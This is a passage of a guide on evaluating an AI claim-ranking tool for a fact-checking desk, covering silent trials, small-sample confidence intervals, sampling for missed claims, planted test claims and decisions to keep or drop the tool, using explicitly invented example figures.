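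Reporters need to give their own answers before they see the tool's reasons. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an expert judged 1,000 legal documents blind and marked 73 as relevant. The researchers then showed him an AI's reasoning on documents he had rejected. He changed his mind on ten and moved six more to borderline. No second expert checked whether his new judgments were right or the AI had merely persuaded him, and nobody gave him arguments against the documents he had accepted.

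### Step 3: compare the tool with the present method

Hospitals sometimes run a new AI tool in "silent mode", where it produces results that nobody acts on. *Evaluation and Monitoring* notes that these results can differ substantially from those in the tool's original validation study. The desk runs its tool this way for ten working days. Maya chooses her ten claims as usual, and the tool's list goes into a file that nobody opens.

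A random list would be too easy for a tool to beat, but a newsroom's present method isn't perfect either. Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post told Poynter (2018) that he had read a CNN transcript and missed a claim that the ClaimBuster software then found.

At the end of the second week, the editor puts both lists into one file in the same format, removes duplicates and shuffles the order. She also includes the claims the tool ranked 11th to 30th, for use later. Tom, who has stayed out of the morning meetings, marks the claims that belonged among the week's five.

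| Invented result over ten days | Claims listed | Marked by Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's top ten | 100 | 11 |
| Maya's ten | 100 | 9 |
| On both lists | | 5 |

The tool found six of the marked claims that Maya missed, and Maya found four that the tool missed, so the two lists complement each other. Together they contain 15 good claims, and a desk that replaced Maya's skim with the tool would have lost four of her nine. The 6–4 split doesn't show that the tool chooses better, since ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly about three times in four.

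### How uncertain small samples are

Before the trial, the vendor had demonstrated the tool on a televised leaders' debate, and the editor liked 8 of the top 10 claims. The true rate behind such a result could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The usual textbook formula fails here, because it gives a range from 55% to an impossible 105%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, among others. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the American standards institute, gives the formula:

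(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 out of 10, p is 0.8 and the formula becomes (0.992 ± 0.314) ÷ 1.384, or 49% to 94%. The exact binomial method, which is more conservative, gives 44% to 97%.

| Good items | Observed share | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
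| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

The same calculation applies to published trials. In the Northwestern field test, a reporter found that 15.8% of the sampled items were highly rated and new to her, which is consistent with 3 of 19 items. The interval for that share runs from about 6% to 38%, so the week's 274 items could have held from 15 to 103 such leads.

These intervals account only for chance in sampling, and only for material like the sample. In the silent run, 11 of the tool's 100 claims were good, which gives an interval of 6% to 19%, well below the demonstration's range. The demonstration used a debate, which has more checkable claims than an ordinary day's news, and the editor judged it by whether she liked a claim, which is an easier test. Claims from the same day may also all concern the same story, so the desk learns more from ten claims on each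 of ten days than from 100 on a single day.

### Step 4: use the tool and keep a log

In weeks 3 and 4 Maya works with the tool. She writes down her own ideas before opening its list so she can tell afterwards which claims she already knew about.

| Log entry | Two weeks (invented) |
|---|---|
| Mornings Maya opened the list | 9 of 10 |
| Time spent reading it | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Claims taken up for research | 9 |
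| Of these, already in Maya's notes | 4 |
| Checks published | 5 |
| Of these, new to the desk | 3 |
| Time spent on claims that led nowhere | 6 hours |

The row for mornings matters because interest fades. *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) reports that claims Duke University emailed to American fact-checkers led to 11 published checks from January to August 2018, six of them in the first several weeks. Only a few of the roughly 50 statements in each email were good, so fact-checkers stopped opening the emails when they were busy. A two-week log covers only the period when a tool is new, so the desk should keep the log for another week after three months, and include a busy week if it can.

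### Looking for missed claims

The desk still doesn't know what both Maya and the tool missed. To find out, it could read a random sample of the almost 300,000 sentences that the tool didn't show over four weeks. Suppose Tom reads 300 and finds none worth checking.

A newsroom might draw 300 sentences at random from those the tool didn't show and find none worth checking. If 1% of the unshown sentences were worth checking, the chance of that result would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is the basis of the rule of three, which states that when something happens zero times in n tries, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. Here the limit is 1%, or some 3,000 missed claims in a pool of 300,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the rule for surgeons.

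The figure of 3,000 is an upper limit, so nobody should plan on it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people feed them into later decisions, and advises using whatever else is known. The audit can't distinguish between very different situations. If the pool held 60 good claims, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 94% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to 60, Tom would have to read 15,000 sentences and find no good claims, which would take over 40 hours at ten seconds each.

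Parties to American lawsuits face the same problem when they have to hand over relevant documents from collections that can run to millions. Software ranks the documents, and people read from the top until they decide to stop. To estimate what they missed, they commonly sample the unread documents and measure elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant.

Sampling only the unread documents in a review can badly overstate recall. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in such reviews, gives a hypothetical example. Reviewers accept 250,000 documents, reject 750,000 and leave 4 million unread. A sample of the unread pile suggests that it contains 80,000 relevant documents, so recall seems to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the other two piles show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents were relevant and that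 the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000. The real recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

In the Redgrave study, recall was 100% when measured by checking the discarded documents, but 64% when measured on a random sample of the whole collection. The software had discarded nothing relevant, and the human reviewers had missed the other 36% of relevant documents. American judges in the Uber and insulin pricing cases have refused to accept a sample of the discarded documents alone.

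A newsroom should therefore also sample the claims that the tool showed and a reporter passed over. Tom rereads 40 of the 81 claims that Maya skipped in weeks 3 and 4 and marks two as good, which suggests that she skipped about four good claims in all. ACEDS also notes that losses compound across steps. If search terms keep 50% of the relevant documents and the ranking finds 70% of those, the whole process finds 35%. A newsroom tool can lose claims in its choice of sources, its transcription, its filters and its ranking, so a vendor's recall figure for the ranking alone leaves out losses in the first three steps.

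The sample sizes lawyers use are too small for this trial. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* suggests reading 6,000 discarded documents when testing search terms, and warns that no practical sample may be enough if relevant items are extremely rare. In the silent run, the desk knows of 20 good claims among 150,000 sentences, so 6,000 random sentences would contain fewer than one of them on average. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes a method that draws random documents until it has a set number of relevant ones, then checks whether the ranking finds them. Collecting ten good claims this way would require reading about 75,000 sentences.

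Three other methods cost much less.

The desk lists the claims that other fact-checkers and rival newsrooms covered during the trial, made by people whose words the tool should have picked up. Sources include Google's Fact Check Explorer and Fact-Check Insights, a free dataset announced in the Duke Reporters' Lab's *Duke lab gives fact-checkers, researchers new tools to thwart misinformation* (2023). The desk finds 12 such claims, and 7 of them (58%, with a Wilson interval of 32% to 81%) were in the tool's daily top ten.

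The five misses are more useful than the percentage, because the desk can trace the cause of each one. Two of the missed claims ranked between 11th and 30th, and one ranked about 2,000th. Another came from a radio station that the tool doesn't monitor, and the last was garbled by a transcription error. The trial can't reveal claims that everybody overlooked. It should also use claims newer than the tool's language model, because the model's training data may otherwise include the published fact-checks.

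Misses should be most common just below the tool's cut-off. Tom's shuffled file included the 200 claims ranked 11th to 30th over ten days, and he marked seven as good. Maya had already found two of those seven. Seven in 200 is 3.5%, barely above the editor's limit of one in 30 (3.3%), and the interval is 2% to 7%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit. A list of 30 would take Maya another 20 minutes a day and add about two good claims every three days.

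Maya would often stop too soon if she read only until she had seen, say, 20 bad claims in a row, a rule similar to those that reviewers of legal documents use. When only 3.5% of claims are good, 20 claims in a row will all be bad about half the time.

A larger newsroom can sample from every band of scores and weight the results by the size of each band. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling equally from ten bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combined bands with extra sampling of high scores. On one company's data, the squared error was about a fifth of that from random sampling with the same 2,500 labels.

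The weights can still make an estimate sensitive to a single label. The Times's developers labelled 400 pairs of pages, concentrating on those near their cut-off. In the band just below it, each of the 150 sampled pairs stood for almost 13,700 others, so one overlooked duplicate would have changed the result a great deal. They estimated recall at 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.00.

**Planted claims.** The editor adds 20 claims of her own to a copy of one day's material, so that none can reach a live list. Ten are about national politics and ten about local matters, such as a bus contract. The tool puts nine of the national claims in its top 30 but only five of the local ones. Ten of each are too few to prove a bias, but the gap is a reason to test more local claims. This method can find only the kinds of failure she thought to test for.

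### When to drop, change or keep a tool

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every published check from the list was already in the reporter's notes | Drop it |
| The present method finds nearly everything the tool finds, in about the same time | Drop it |
| Reporters like the leads but have no time to pursue them | Drop it, at least until staffing changes |
| The licence costs more than the extra checks are worth to the newsroom | Drop it |
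| Good claims often rank just below the cut-off | Lengthen the list or rewrite the criteria |
| Misses come mostly from one source, language or step | Have the vendor fix that step, then test it again |
| The list holds good claims but reporters skip it in busy weeks | Have a person shorten it |
| The tool leads to checks the desk would have missed, within the agreed time, and reporters still open it when busy | Keep it |

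Lack of time or money can end a promising project. The Associated Press (AP) has been piloting Local Lede, which sends local newsrooms tips drawn from federal sources. News Machines reports that some newsrooms found the tips interesting but had no time to pursue them, and that the AP accepted that the tool might not survive. *Show Me the Work* (2025) reports that fact-checkers with few resources could no longer afford the paid features of tools for finding claims in live debates. The evaluation should therefore include the tool's price after the trial.

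Duke's emails are an example of when to change a tool instead of dropping it. In North Carolina, a journalist went through the software's top 50 claims each day, removed the irrelevant ones and sent the rest to reporters with a note on why they might be worth checking. Adair and colleagues found that this improved engagement, though the comparison covered only about seven weeks, and Duke staff also had more personal contact with those reporters. The lab then tried an edited selection with national fact-checkers, who still seemed to prefer it, according to Nieman Lab. An editor may also remove good claims, so the desk should check a sample of the ones she rejects.

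The regional desk's tool passes the test the editor set in week 1, with three new published checks from ten minutes of reading a day. But three checks in two weeks is consistent with a long-run average of between fewer than one and almost nine per two weeks (the exact Poisson interval for a count of three). She therefore signs for three months instead of a year, asks the vendor to add the missing radio station, and has Maya continue her own skim in a shorter form.

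### What to test again, and when

The desk keeps its 100 labelled sentences and 20 planted claims as a standing test. When the vendor changes the model or the prompt, the editor reruns the test and checks which claims rose or fell. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so she first runs the old version twice to see how much its results vary when nothing has changed.

A new subject needs new labels, because the old ones contain neither its vocabulary nor the desk's view of what matters about it. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models that classify the mood of social media posts dropped by up to 23.4% at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic and by up to 15.6% in the week of the 2020 US election. Classifying mood is a different task from choosing claims, so these figures are a reason to test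 again but don't predict how much a claim-choosing tool's accuracy would fall. Within a week of a major new story breaking, Maya and Tom should label 50 fresh sentences, and the editor should compare one day's lists blind.

An election changes which speakers and sources a tool needs to follow, as well as the subjects. In 2018, Duke's software kept sending fact-checkers statements by CNN's own journalists, partly because its staff lists were outdated. The lab had also added tweets from state parties and close races, which Kessler found too local for a national audience. Before a campaign starts, a newsroom should update the names and accounts that its tool follows, test the tool with planted claims by new candidates, and repeat the week of blind comparison. Reporters will have less time to notice a bad list once the campaign is under way.
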